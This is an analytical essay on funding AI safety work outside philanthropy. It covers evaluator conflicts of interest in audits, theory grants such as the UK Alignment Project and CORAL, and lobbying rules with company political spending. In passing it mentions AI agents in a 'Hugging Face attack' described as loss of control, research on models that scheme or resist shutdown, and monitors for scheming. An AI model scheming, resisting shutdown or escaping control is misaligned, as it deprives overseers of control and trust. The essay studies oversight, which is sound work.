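Illinois' SB 315 provides for annual independent audits of frontier developers from 2028. This is the most direct form of demand, because developers can't skip the audit in a bad year. Two California bills introduced in 2025 took less direct routes. SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers. Certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits, which would have given them a reason to buy audits. AB 1405 would have regulated AI auditors through a public register and a way to report their misconduct, without requiring anyone to buy an audit.

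SB 813's incentive could be strong. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reported. A company facing claims like that would pay a great deal for a certificate that helped its defence, but it would also want the certificate to be easy to get.

European rules already create some demand for outside evaluation. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers of the riskiest models to use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has looked for a qualified evaluator and found none. Other laws depend on evaluation without clearly funding it. Apollo Research argues that weak access for evaluators could undermine the aims of the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE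 Act. Apollo would profit from deeper access, and it published several arguments for embedded evaluation in the weeks before it signed with OpenAI. Its point is still sound, because a rule about dangerous models is hard to enforce if nobody outside the developer can tell which models are dangerous.

Pledges take effect faster than laws but are easier to break. OpenAI says its November assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed in September 2026. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. OpenAI cited the accord but not Altman's earlier promise of employee-like access, which thezvi takes as a sign that it is retreating to the weaker commitment. Nobody could sue OpenAI for such a retreat, so a single statute with a set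 date gives evaluators a stronger reason to hire staff than several pledges do.

Even a strict audit law would create a fairly small market. If ten developers each had to buy a $1 million audit every year, the total of $10 million would be less than a third of what Redwood's latest grant provides annually. Audits could cost far more if they covered every important training run, which Apollo Research wants to make standard. In a paper on "training-run assessments", Apollo argues that testing only the finished model will not be enough to detect scheming. An assessor would also examine the training data, the rewards, the intermediate versions and how the developer responded to warning signs. Developers will resist a law that requires so much more work.

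Requiring audits before anyone knows how to do them well is also risky. UK AISI thinks the science is too young for an independent evaluation to certify that a model is safe. It sees evaluations as a way to check particular claims and encourage developers to do better. If the law requires a certificate anyway, developers will find someone to issue it, though the most careful evaluators may refuse.

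Insurers could eventually become buyers too, but there is little evidence that they are yet. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that raised $15 million in 2025, offers insurance for AI agents and has them audited against a standard it helped to write. An insurer has good reason to want an accurate test, since it pays the claim if the test is wrong. But if the policy limits its loss to $50 million, it has no financial reason to care whether an accident costs $50 million or $50 billion. Insurers may therefore pay for tests of ordinary failures in business software but do little to support research on catastrophes.

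### When the tested company pays

*Audit Cards* (2025) points out that audited companies have strong incentives to game audits and to influence how auditors report the results. This matters even when auditors aren't corrupt, if they notice which clients come back.

Suppose an evaluator expects to earn V from a client in future, and that publishing a harsh report rather than a mild one raises the chance of losing the client by q. A mild report is risky too. With probability p somebody will show that it was too kind, which would cost the evaluator L in business from everyone else. If money is all that matters, the evaluator does better with the mild report whenever

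qV > pL

For example, suppose a contract pays $2 million a year and could last another five years, so V is $10 million. If q is 40 percent, the harsh report costs the evaluator $4 million on average. If p is 10 percent and L is $20 million, the mild report costs it $2 million on average. The evaluator therefore loses less money by writing the mild report, even though its reputation is worth twice as much as the contract.

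Financial auditing shows what can go wrong when companies pay their own auditors. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other services to it, mainly consulting. The consulting more than doubled what Andersen stood to lose by annoying Enron's managers. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding large debts, and Andersen soon collapsed too. Companies still pay their own auditors, but in 2002 Congress banned auditors from selling them many other services, moved the choice of auditor from managers to a committee of the board, and created a supervisory body financed by fees on listed companies.

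Credit rating agencies once sold their ratings to investors. From the 1970s they increasingly charged bond issuers instead, partly because investors could photocopy a rating without paying for it, another example of the public goods problem. Charging issuers created a conflict of interest, because an issuer could ask several agencies for a preliminary view and hire the most generous. Moody's later downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities to which it gave its top rating in 2006. Falling house prices would have caused many of those downgrades no matter who paid for the ratings, but official inquiries into the financial crisis also blamed the agencies' dependence on issuers.

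Reformers have proposed several remedies, each of which changes a different part of the inequality. If a regulator assigns the evaluator, or every developer pays into a common pool that someone else spends, an evaluator no longer loses the client by writing a harsh report, and q falls towards zero. Giving evaluators the right to publish raises p, because other researchers can examine their work. In the example, raising p from 10 to 30 percent would make the mild report cost $6 million, so an honest report would be more profitable. Banning evaluators from selling other services to the same client reduces V.

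The first of these remedies has good experimental evidence behind it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) studied factories in Gujarat, India, that had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers had auditors assigned at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal standard. The factories in this group then cut their pollution.

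The experiment changed several things together, so it can't show how much pooled payment would achieve alone. Repeat measurements may explain much of the result, and these are much harder to take from a private AI model than from a chimney. To find out how dangerous bad actors could make its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI deliberately trained them to be more harmful. *Strengthening safety with external testing* explains that this took so many resources that OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods and results rather than repeat the work. OpenAI recorded which of their recommendations it had adopted and gave reasons for rejecting the rest. External review was a sensible way to save money, but the reviewers still had to rely on OpenAI's experiments.

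If a regulator assigned evaluators, it would also need enough who have no ties to the developers, and there are few. In 2010, Congress told the Securities and Exchange Commission to study a system for assigning credit rating agencies, but the commission has never implemented one. A pool of fees would be easier to start because developers already have the Frontier Model Forum, but the closest existing example, the Forum's AI Safety Fund, seems to be winding down.

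A prize is another way to avoid a long relationship with one client. In 2025, OpenAI offered $500,000 to people who found new vulnerabilities in gpt-oss. Entrants had little future income from OpenAI to protect, so V was small. But OpenAI still defined the task. In *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, Weedon (2025) asks who decides what counts as evidence and which risks deserve attention. The contest sought unreported flaws, so entrants had no reason to check whether OpenAI had fixed the old ones.

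These remedies all deal with money, but a developer can also reward a friendly evaluator with access. METR has already removed the fee and still had to accept a narrower study than it wanted. Only a legal right of access to the relevant models, records and staff would solve this, so the wording of audit laws matters. If a law makes a developer pay for an audit but lets it choose what to show, the audit will serve as advertising for the developer.

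### Evaluation work that still needs donors

Private tests for frontier developers, security testing and the monitoring of business agents have the best prospects of attracting non-philanthropic funding. Governments will probably also keep paying for tests for cyberattack and biological weapons risks, which fit the mandates of their security services. The remaining work is harder to sell, mostly because it benefits people other than the company that would have to agree to it.

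None of the four assessments at OpenAI examines whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments, though thezvi considers this the primary function of an embedded evaluator. A developer gains a little from having someone confirm that it keeps its commitments, but has a strong reason to avoid the check if it breaks them. An audit law could create funding for this work if it covered a company's conduct as well as its models.

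Research on future models is a different case, because a developer might welcome the findings but can't use them yet. In *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), Apollo reports that evaluations are now its second priority, behind what it calls the science of scheming. It wants to know whether future models will have bad goals by default and whether training against such goals will fail. Apollo can't find this out by testing today's models, but those tests are what customers will buy, so the work it can most easily sell is no longer the work it most wants to do. If its donors left, commercial pressure would probably make evaluations its first priority again.

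Methods for investigating large groups of agents fall somewhere between the two. After the inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, said there were no good ways to understand what many agents working together were doing. The records were so long that the investigators had to delegate much of the reading to other AI agents, whose analysis was often wrong or overconfident, according to Mother Jones. OpenAI now has an obvious reason to pay for better tools but less reason to share them, even though the next group of agents that needs investigating may belong to a competitor.

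The last gap is in shared measurement. Developers report different tests under different conditions, so a regulator or customer often can't compare two models or tell how reliable a score is. This confusion doesn't hurt the people who design the tests. Making results comparable requires the dull work of developing common methods, repeating measurements and testing old models that no longer interest customers. METR says independent funding lets it pursue the most promising research and set standards of evidence. Its measurements of how long a task AI agents can complete are free to everyone, including the companies whose models it measures, and none of those companies would gain much by paying for them alone.

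## Agent foundations and other theoretical research

Companies and investors will pay for almost no agent foundations research. Governments do fund some theory, but so far not reliably. In 2025 and 2026, a programme led by the British government raised £27 million for alignment research and invited mathematicians, economists and complexity theorists to apply. However, most of the theory it is known to have funded differs from agent foundations, and the programme seems to have stopped after one round.

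### Why companies and investors stay away

A company that funded agent foundations research might wait many years for a result and would then have nothing to sell. If someone proves a theorem about which agents will let people switch them off, every competitor can read the proof. A start-up that produced only theorems would also struggle to find investors.

When frontier developers pooled money in the AI Safety Fund, they asked for work that was more practical than theoretical research. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes calls for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents and synthetic content. Eleven grantees shared more than $5 million for projects such as Apollo Research's monitors for scheming.

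Outsiders also find it hard to judge the quality of the research. Even a sympathetic donor, Open Philanthropy, had trouble judging the work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Berkeley nonprofit that did most to establish agent foundations. In 2016 Open Philanthropy asked experts to review MIRI's papers, and gave $500,000 despite strong reservations. The next year it awarded $3.75 million over three years, partly because a leading machine learning researcher thought highly of MIRI's new work on logical induction, which concerns how an agent should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved. If one reviewer's opinion can matter that much to a donor with specialist staff, a product manager is unlikely to be able to judge the work alone.

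In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and communications ahead of technical research. Its leaders thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed before someone built a dangerously capable system, so they wanted governments to stop anyone from building one. By the middle of the year MIRI had parted with its agent foundations team. It gave up the research because it thought too little time remained, not because it had lost a donor. A new funder could not have changed that, and a company that shared MIRI's view would have even less reason to start such research.

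Some other theorists have kept their donors. Good Ventures' *Timaeus* records a grant of $1,557,000 in January 2025 to a group that uses singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, to study how a model's training data and design affect its behaviour in new situations. An advantage of this theory is that researchers can test it on existing models.

### The Alignment Project

UK AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million (then about $20 million) and a coalition of governments, companies and philanthropies. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compared this with about $12 million that Open Philanthropy had given to technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. The government-led round was therefore larger than a year of the main funder's grants for comparable research. The $168 million that Coefficient Giving reports for 2024 covers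 a much broader category.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) received more than 800 applications for the round from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60. By the time AISI announced the awards in February 2026, new partners had raised the total from £15 million to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The average award was about £450,000, so the original £15 million would have covered only 33 projects. The partners who joined later therefore paid for nearly half of the round.

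Companies usually avoid funding theory, and OpenAI's £5.6 million contribution is weak evidence that it would pay for agent foundations alone, because the money went to the whole programme, including its experiments. In the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, said that no organisation would solve the hardest problems alone and that independent teams should test different approaches. This is a sensible reason for a company to join a pooled fund. Joining also earned OpenAI a government press release at an international summit.

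The other backers included Microsoft, Anthropic, Schmidt Sciences and agencies in Canada and Australia. Only OpenAI's share is public, so it is impossible to tell how much of the £27 million was philanthropy. At the launch, the UK government also announced up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon Web Services. Theorists mostly need salaries, so if the £27 million includes these credits, it overstates how much the programme could help them.

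UK AISI wanted theory because tests only show that a model behaved well on the examples someone thought to try, and a capable system searching for a way round a rule may find an example nobody tried. A proof covers every case that satisfies its assumptions. Andrea Lincoln, a computer scientist who advises AISI's programme, makes this argument on its website, where she calls provable guarantees appropriate when a solution "must be robust to optimization pressure". Governments already accept similar reasoning in cryptography, where they would not trust a code just because the first few attackers failed to break it.

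The list of priorities reproduced in My Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project* runs from the most theoretical subjects to the most empirical. It begins with information theory and cryptography, followed by computational complexity, economic and game theory, probabilistic methods and learning theory. Interpretability, benchmarks and experiments come near the end. The list does not name agent foundations but includes several of the field's questions under other subjects.

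UK AISI and the winners' universities have described some of the awards. These six show how broad "theory" can be:

| Project | What it investigates | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| A Mathematical Model of Misalignment (Van Roy, Stanford) | How a training process can produce a catastrophically misaligned system | Theory |
| Mechanism and information design (Bergemann, Morris and colleagues) | Which rules and incentives keep an AI system under control | Economic theory |
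| Designing Human-AI Interactions (Smolin and Dworczak) | Misalignment, robustness and trust | Economic theory |
| (Mis)aligned Preferences (Duchi, Van Roy and Johari, Stanford) | What data an agent needs to reflect people's honest preferences | Mostly statistical theory |
| Precision optimisation (Silverstein and Ganguli, Stanford) | Whether a new training method makes the outcome more predictable | Theory, then large experiments |
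| Scientist AI (LawZero) | How to build a system with little agency that people can inspect | System design |

Four of the six are mainly theoretical. This is a poor guide to the proportion among all 60, because press offices choose what to publicise and purely practical work also won awards. For example, ELLIS Institute Tübingen (2026) reported success for researchers working on the security and safety of AI agents.

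Van Roy's project, which Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes in one sentence, comes closest to agent foundations. Researchers in that agenda have long asked which kinds of agent would seek resources and resist shutdown whatever their final goal, a tendency they call instrumental convergence. A general model of how training produces a dangerous system would have to address much the same question. The economists' work is less closely related to agent foundations. Toulouse School of Economics' *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026) announces an award to two theorists who study incentives and information, subjects that economics departments supported long before AI became a concern.

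So theoretical research in general has some funders other than donors. To see whether the same is true of agent foundations in the narrower sense, it helps to look at a group that does little else.

### CORAL's two researchers

The Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL) consists of Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, who are trying to build a mathematical theory of agents. They start from learning theory, which often measures an algorithm by its regret:

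regret = reward of an agent that knew its environment from the start − reward of the agent that had to learn

An algorithm with provably low regret learns quickly enough that its initial lack of information only slightly lowers its overall performance. Kosoy wants to prove similar results about powerful AI agents, and eventually about methods for aligning them.

Existing theory is not enough, for two reasons. First, an ordinary learning algorithm tries each action to find out what it does, which is dangerous if one of the actions would destroy the laboratory. No algorithm can guarantee low regret if it can learn that an action is disastrous only by taking it. Second, agents may have to learn about one another. An agent can learn how another agent behaves only if the truth is among the hypotheses it considers, but the other agent may be just as complex and may be modelling it in return. Kosoy's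 approach, infra-Bayesianism, lets an agent consider sets of probability distributions and prepare for the worst one in the set, so it can act well without an exact model of the other agent.

In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy asked donors on Manifund for money to hire a third researcher for about a year. The appeal raised nothing and attracted no comments, so its failure may reflect how few people noticed it more than what they thought of the mathematics.

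CORAL had spent about $400,000 over the previous year. The money came from ARIA (Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency), SFF, MIRI, the Long-Term Future Fund and a donor lottery, in which donors pool their money and one of them, drawn at random, decides where it goes. MIRI and the Long-Term Future Fund paid Kosoy directly instead of funding the group. Four of the five sources were philanthropic, but ARIA is a public body with no obligation to support AI safety as a charitable cause.

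The public share may since have grown. ALTER, the Israeli nonprofit that pays Kosoy's salary, says her work is supported until about the end of 2027 by "AISI / ARIA and Open Philanthropy funding". It doesn't give the amounts or name the UK AISI programme. If the public share is large, CORAL is the best available example of agent foundations research with a non-philanthropic funder. Otherwise, the group still depends on donors.

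CORAL also depends on the main funder indirectly, through ALTER, which expects Coefficient Giving and SFF to provide most of its base budget through 2028, though it was still finalising some of the grants. ALTER says that Kosoy's research is now largely separate from its own work, but it still handles some of her administration. If ALTER closed, a government that wanted to keep funding her would first need to find another organisation to receive the money. This is a small obstacle compared with losing a grant, but independent researchers often have no university that could take on that role.

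### A second round that did not open

When UK AISI announced its 60 awards, it said applications for the next round would open that summer. Its *Our priority research areas* still said this in March. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* said a similar programme was "unlikely" in 2026, although the institute expected to run further academic grant programmes.

UK AISI has not said why the round was cancelled. Geoffrey Irving, who was its chief scientist when the Alignment Project launched, now leads Resolution. Resolution has $160 million from Coefficient Giving, more than four times the Alignment Project's total value. His move may have nothing to do with the cancelled round, but it suggests that a donor can weaken a government programme as well as supplement it, by offering its best people more money to do the work elsewhere.

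The 41 shortlisted applicants who did not receive funding in the first round probably lost the most. They had spent weeks refining their proposals with experts assigned by UK AISI and would have been well placed to try again. A university professor can return to other work while waiting for a new call, but someone who left a job to write a proposal on agent foundations might have to leave the field.

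The next programme could also be narrower. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* describes an earlier scheme, the 2025 Challenge Fund, which offered academic institutions and nonprofits £50,000 to £200,000 per project. The Alignment Project paid up to £1 million and also accepted start-ups and independent teams. If "academic grant programs" means something like the Challenge Fund, a mathematician at Stanford will be little affected, but an unaffiliated theorist may be unable to apply.

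Some of the coalition's funding might continue even if UK AISI runs no more rounds. Amii (2026), a Canadian AI institute, says its two winning projects were funded by a Canadian research programme, which backed four researchers in the country as part of the Alignment Project. Canada could do that again without Britain, but the shared competition, with its 800 applicants and unusually long list of theoretical questions, would disappear.

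### ARIA and the fund for multi-agent safety

ARIA is better suited to speculative theory than most public funders. Parliament created it to support ambitious research, and the law allows it to favour projects with a high risk of failure if the potential benefit is large enough. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme is more than twice the size of the Alignment Project.

Safeguarded AI aims to provide mathematical guarantees for AI systems that do particular jobs, such as balancing an electricity grid. Researchers would write a formal model of the grid and a specification of what must not happen to it. An AI system would then propose a way of running the grid and a proof that it meets the specification, and a simpler program would check the proof. The guarantee depends on the model's accuracy, since a correct proof about an inaccurate model would not prevent a blackout. Writing such models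 requires very abstract mathematics, so the programme can employ theorists. However, the work doesn't require them to settle what an agent is, and most of the budget is likely to go to making the method work.

ARIA also backs a newer fund for the risks that arise when many AI agents interact. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* names Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and ARIA as partners and Google.org, Google's charitable arm, as a supporter. Applicants could request either up to $300,000 or between $300,000 and $1 million, for one or two years. The deadline was August 8, 2026. The $10 million would cover ten grants of $1 million or 33 of $300,000.

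The funding pool is encouraging because it gives companies a cheaper way to support multi-agent safety, which Delaney and colleagues expected them to go on ignoring. The partners expect markets to solve some multi-agent problems and others to "fall through the gaps". The topics include collusion between agents and enforceable contracts between them, and they overlap with older theoretical work on when rational agents cooperate.

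But the fund is hard to count as an alternative to philanthropy. Schmidt Sciences, which runs it, and Google.org are both donors, and the partners have not published how much each contributes. Grants of one or two years also suit simulating competing agents better than trying to find the right definition of an agent.

### How a public call changes the question

Public funding can change theoretical research even when nobody intends to interfere. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* says that it deliberately chose areas that the AI safety community underrates, and it arranged them by discipline to attract people from outside the field. That was a good way to recruit economists who had never considered alignment, but it also meant that applicants had to describe their problems in terms that an economist or other specialist would recognise.

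Economic theory shows what this can gain and lose. UK AISI asked how well a safety mechanism would work if the AI system had options its designers didn't know about, and the AI Security Institute pointed applicants to a 2005 paper by Bergemann and Morris on designing rules that rely on fewer assumptions. An argument that the economist Gabriel Carroll developed for contracts gives the flavour. Suppose that a manager pays a worker a share s of whatever value v the worker produces. The manager knows of one thing the worker could do, which would produce v₀ and cost the worker c₀ in effort. The worker may have other options that the manager has never imagined, but will choose one, with cost c, only if it is at least as rewarding:

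sv − c ≥ sv₀ − c₀

Effort can't cost less than nothing, so c is at least zero, and therefore

v ≥ v₀ − c₀/s

If the worker gets half of the value, and the known option would produce 100 at a cost of 10, the manager can count on the worker to produce at least 80. This holds even if the manager can't list the worker's other options, and we would want the same guarantee for a system that can find options its designers didn't think of.

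The argument assumes that the worker wants the payment. This is a safe assumption about most employees, but nobody knows how to ensure that a trained AI system wants what its designers reward. An agent foundations researcher would probably start by asking what it means for such a system to want anything. An economist can do excellent work without addressing that question, and she has little reason to take it up when a funding call sorts proposals by discipline.

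Bergemann and Morris's paper with Andrew Koh, *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, concerns how to govern an agent whose abilities and aims are partly hidden. According to Knowledge Problem's *What transactive energy already knows*, the paper went viral on social media. Agent foundations papers seldom get that much attention. The paper's title nearly matches that of their Alignment Project award, so the grant probably supported it.

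The call required less of a change from Kosoy. The UK AI Security Institute's *Learning Theory* cites her work and asks for guarantees about agents that can run on real hardware. Theorists often reason about an ideal learner called a Solomonoff inductor, which considers every program that could have produced what it has observed. A program ℓ bits long starts with a weight proportional to 2^−ℓ, so shorter explanations get more weight. No computer can do this in full. The institute wants a similar preference for simple explanations that makes good planning feasible, with a running time that is polynomial in the length of the description. For a 100-bit description, a method that takes the cube of the length needs a million steps, while one that checks every 100-bit program needs about 10³⁰. Kosoy was already looking for such methods, so the government could offer funding for her question almost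 as she had posed it.

The practical conditions are harder on groups like hers. The AI Security Institute's *How to apply* gave applicants six weeks to submit a first proposal, which favours those with a grants office. The institute judged proposals partly on whether the work was "actionable", with tangible outputs and some connection to the needs of industry or regulators. Each funder in the coalition could also score proposals by its own criteria, so a research question could lose support because it didn't interest a particular company or country.

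Successful applicants normally received their money monthly in arrears, after reporting on milestones. CORAL spends an average of about $33,000 a month, which a university could easily advance but two people and a small host might struggle to cover. Milestones also suit theoretical research poorly. A researcher who discovers in the fourth month that her central definition is wrong may have made the most important progress of the project, but she will still have to report missing the theorem due in the sixth. This makes it safest for applicants to promise results they have already nearly proved.

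Public money is still better than a donor's in some ways. A proof that a popular safety method cannot work would embarrass a company that sells the method, but a science ministry would have little reason to suppress it. Governments also support theorists through university posts, which can last for decades. These posts may be the most durable non-philanthropic funding the agenda could find, provided its researchers can persuade mathematics, economics or computer science departments to hire them. Many of these researchers now publish on forums, and departments give forum posts little weight when they hire professors.

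### Does the research deserve more money?

A payer might refuse to fund agent foundations because it doubts the research will help, rather than because others would get the benefit. In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025) tries to explain why a researcher who wants to make real AI systems safe would spend his days reading mathematics and "pacing around thinking really hard". He says the agents he worries about don't exist yet and would be too dangerous to build for an experiment, and he thinks today's models don't show the phenomenon he wants to understand. He also thinks the field already has enough information about agents and lacks only an understanding of it, so an experiment would be a formality.

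Altair's best comparison is with the theory of computation. Alan Turing found the right definition of a general-purpose computer and used it to work out what one could do before anyone had built one. The result applied to machines made of valves, transistors or anything else. Altair expects that finding an equally clean definition of a powerful agent that accepts correction, if one exists, would help people build such an agent.

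In a long reply to his post, a critic disputes almost every step. The critic points out that humans are agents and that current AI models are at least partly agentic, so a theory of agency should apply to both. If it doesn't, there is little reason to trust it about the first dangerous systems, which may be just as untidy. The critic also accuses enthusiasts of remembering the few pieces of pure mathematics that turned out useful and forgetting the rest. Computation may have been an unusually easy idea to formalise. The critic concludes by asking why anyone in AI safety should fund mathematics that isn't concerned with practical use.

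Another commenter defended Altair by listing ideas that began as thought or mathematics, including information theory, formal logic and Einstein's account of simultaneity. Most experiments also lead nowhere, and a low success rate can be worthwhile if the successes are large enough. The critic answered that the physical theories on the list earned acceptance only after people had tested them.

The critic seems right about Altair's rejection of experiments, which is stronger than the agenda needs. A researcher can believe that a theory will matter most for future systems and still ask whether it explains present ones. Donors have begun to fund this kind of work. Schmidt Sciences has asked researchers to find out when "goal" is a useful concept for predicting a model's behaviour and when the behaviour comes from shallower habits or the wording of a prompt. That is close to the question the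 critic most wanted agent foundations to answer, and researchers can study it in existing models.

The objection is weaker against Kosoy's work. Part of her programme aims to explain why deep learning generalises so well, and such an explanation would yield predictions about real networks. Her theorems could still turn out to be irrelevant to alignment, but there are ways to find out. A sceptical funder who treated all theoretical research as one agenda would miss this difference, and would do better to ask each group what observation or proof would change its mind.

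Time is a more serious problem than the lack of experiments. If dangerous systems arrive within a few years, a theory that takes twenty years to develop will come too late, which is roughly why MIRI changed course. The field is also tiny. Shallow Review, a catalogue of technical AI safety research, counted six papers in 2025 on Kosoy's agenda, ten on the theory of how different minds arrive at similar concepts, and nine in its "other corrigibility" category, on whether an AI system will accept correction. Altair hopes for as many researchers as there were nuclear physicists, but training them would take years even if funding were available immediately.

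A small field at least costs little to sustain. CORAL's $400,000 a year is 0.04 percent of the roughly $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. A donor who thought the critic was very probably right could reasonably spend that much in case he was wrong. The same reasoning would not justify spending a hundred times as much, because the extra researchers would mostly be less experienced and would face the same deadline.

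## Policy advocacy and watchdogs

Governments and companies seldom pay people to lobby or criticise them. Efforts to restrain AI companies fail most of the test for non-philanthropic funding because the benefits go mainly to the public, the work improves nobody's product, and the companies usually dislike the findings. Advocates also face legal limits. Company money is the large exception. In 2026, Anthropic gave $40 million to a group that campaigns for AI regulation, slightly more than the British-led Alignment Project awarded to all 60 of its research projects. However, Anthropic has its own views on which regulations it wants.

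### Lobbying with public money

US federal regulations, as published online in the eCFR, bar nonprofits and universities from charging lobbying costs to a federal grant. The ban covers attempts to get a federal or state bill introduced, passed or changed, whether the grantee contacts legislators itself or urges the public to march or write letters. It also covers support for a candidate or a ballot measure, and attending a committee hearing to prepare for lobbying.

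Federal grants can still fund research on policy. A university group with a grant to study how companies report AI accidents could publish a comparison of five reporting systems and explain it to a congressional committee that had asked in writing. It could not charge the grant for time its director spent phoning senators to recommend one of the five. The rule applies only to the grant, so she could make those calls on a donor's money. Staff who lobby for no more than a quarter of their hours in a month usually don't need timesheets to show that the grant didn't pay for their lobbying.

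The UK government has similar rules. Its *Guidance for General Grants* (2025) excludes "paid for lobbying" unless it directly serves the purpose of the grant. Grantees may use the money to answer relevant public consultations, give evidence to select committees and offer independent advice, where this fits the grant's aims. They may not use it to ask for more funding.

The guidance also supports a new covenant in which the government recognises the right of civil society groups to campaign and to hold it to account. Grantees can spend money from other sources as they like, "except where the activity could cause reputational damage to the Government". That exception should worry a group that wants to criticise a minister's deal with an AI company. Departments can deviate from the guidance if they explain why, so a grantee's freedom to campaign depends largely on its own grant agreement.

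ARIA, the British agency that funds speculative research, words its ban more broadly. It prohibits grantees from using its money to try to influence "legislative or regulatory action", and from paying staff or consultants to influence policy.

Rules like these exist for a good reason, since without them a minister could pay supposedly independent groups to demand what the minister already wanted to do. But they also mean that governments can fund the analysis behind an AI law and almost none of the work of getting it passed.

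### What the tax rules allow

American nonprofits that want to lobby usually choose between two legal forms, named after sections of the tax code. A 501(c)(3) is an ordinary charity. Donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income, but the IRS, the federal tax agency, can withdraw the charity's tax exemption if lobbying is a substantial part of its activities. A 501(c)(4) is a "social welfare" organisation. It can make lobbying its main activity, according to the IRS, and can also campaign for candidates as long as that is not its main activity.

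"Substantial" is vague, so charities can opt for fixed limits instead. The amounts below follow from the formula in the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*:

| Charity's annual spending | Most it can spend on lobbying | Share |
|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $100,000 | 20% |
| $2 million | $250,000 | 12.5% |
| $10 million | $650,000 | 6.5% |
| $50 million | $1 million | 2% |

A charity that exceeds its lobbying limit owes a 25 percent tax on the excess, and can lose its tax exemption if it keeps doing so. The limit never rises above $1 million, so a large donor can't turn a charity into a powerful lobbying operation just by making it bigger.

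However, the tax definition of lobbying covers attempts to influence legislation, but not the decisions of courts or government agencies. A charity can therefore press a regulator to write strict rules for AI audits, or file a brief in a lawsuit against an AI company, without using any of its lobbying allowance. Nonpartisan research doesn't count as lobbying either, even when it reaches a firm conclusion about a bill.

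Giving to a 501(c)(4) costs donors more than giving to a charity, because the gifts are generally not deductible as charitable contributions, according to the IRS's *Donations to Section 501(c)(4) organizations*. A donor who saves 35 cents in tax on each dollar given to charity pays $650,000 after tax to give a charity $1 million. The same gift to a 501(c)(4) costs her the full $1 million, or 54 percent more.

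The rule is tighter for private foundations, which may not spend anything on lobbying and owe a tax if they do, under the regulation reproduced on FindLaw. They can give general support to a charity that lobbies within its own limit, provided they don't earmark the money for lobbying. Some AI safety groups work around these limits by running a charity and a 501(c)(4) side by side. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, has an Action Fund for its political work. But the Action Fund still needs donors who can do without a tax deduction, mostly rich individuals, small givers and companies.

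Industry can use trade associations, which can also lobby without limit (Congressional Research Service, 2010). The public has no equivalent body whose members would each gain from lobbying for AI safety.

### Anthropic's $40 million

In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a new 501(c)(4) led by Republican and Democratic strategists (Anthropic, 2026). Five months later, it gave another $20 million (Anthropic, 2026). The company said both gifts were for public education and policy work, and that the group could not use them to influence any federal, state or local election.

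The condition that Anthropic's donation not be used to influence elections surprised almost everyone when it became public in April. Birnbaum's headline, *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety*, was typical of the February coverage, and Anthropic did not correct that impression. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reports that the company disclosed the restriction only after being asked whether the gift complied with a law that bars government contractors from making political contributions. In the meantime, the belief that Anthropic was paying for election advertisements had probably helped Public First Action attract other donors and reassure nervous politicians.

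The restriction matters less than it seems to, because money given for education also raises the limit on campaign spending. Under the usual reading of the tax rules, a 501(c)(4) can devote just under half of its spending to campaigns. A group with $60 million from other donors could spend almost $30 million on elections. If Anthropic adds $40 million for education, the limit rises to almost $50 million, all of which can come from the other donors. The two kinds of spending are also hard to tell apart. Transformer describes an advertisement in which Public First Action praised a New Jersey congressman and told viewers to call him about AI safeguards. It didn't tell them how to vote, so it may not have counted as campaigning.

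By the end of June, the group said it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic's second gift came three weeks later, so the company had supplied at most 25 percent of the total at that point. Most of the other donors are anonymous, as Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) points out. The group may have a broad base of support, or it may depend on a few people who made their money at Anthropic. Dario Amodei gave $1 million of his own to the related super PAC network, according to Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. (A super PAC is a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with a candidate.)

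### Money against regulation

Companies and investors that want lighter rules have spent more. Their main super PAC network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 and soon claimed to have raised $125 million. Its largest backers are the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, with his wife Anna. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that the network wants to block state AI laws and punish the lawmakers who promote them. OpenAI says it is independent of the network, though the company's head of global policy reportedly helped conceive it.

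Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to political groups before the 2026 elections. That figure includes Anthropic's contributions, so it overstates what opponents of regulation had to spend.

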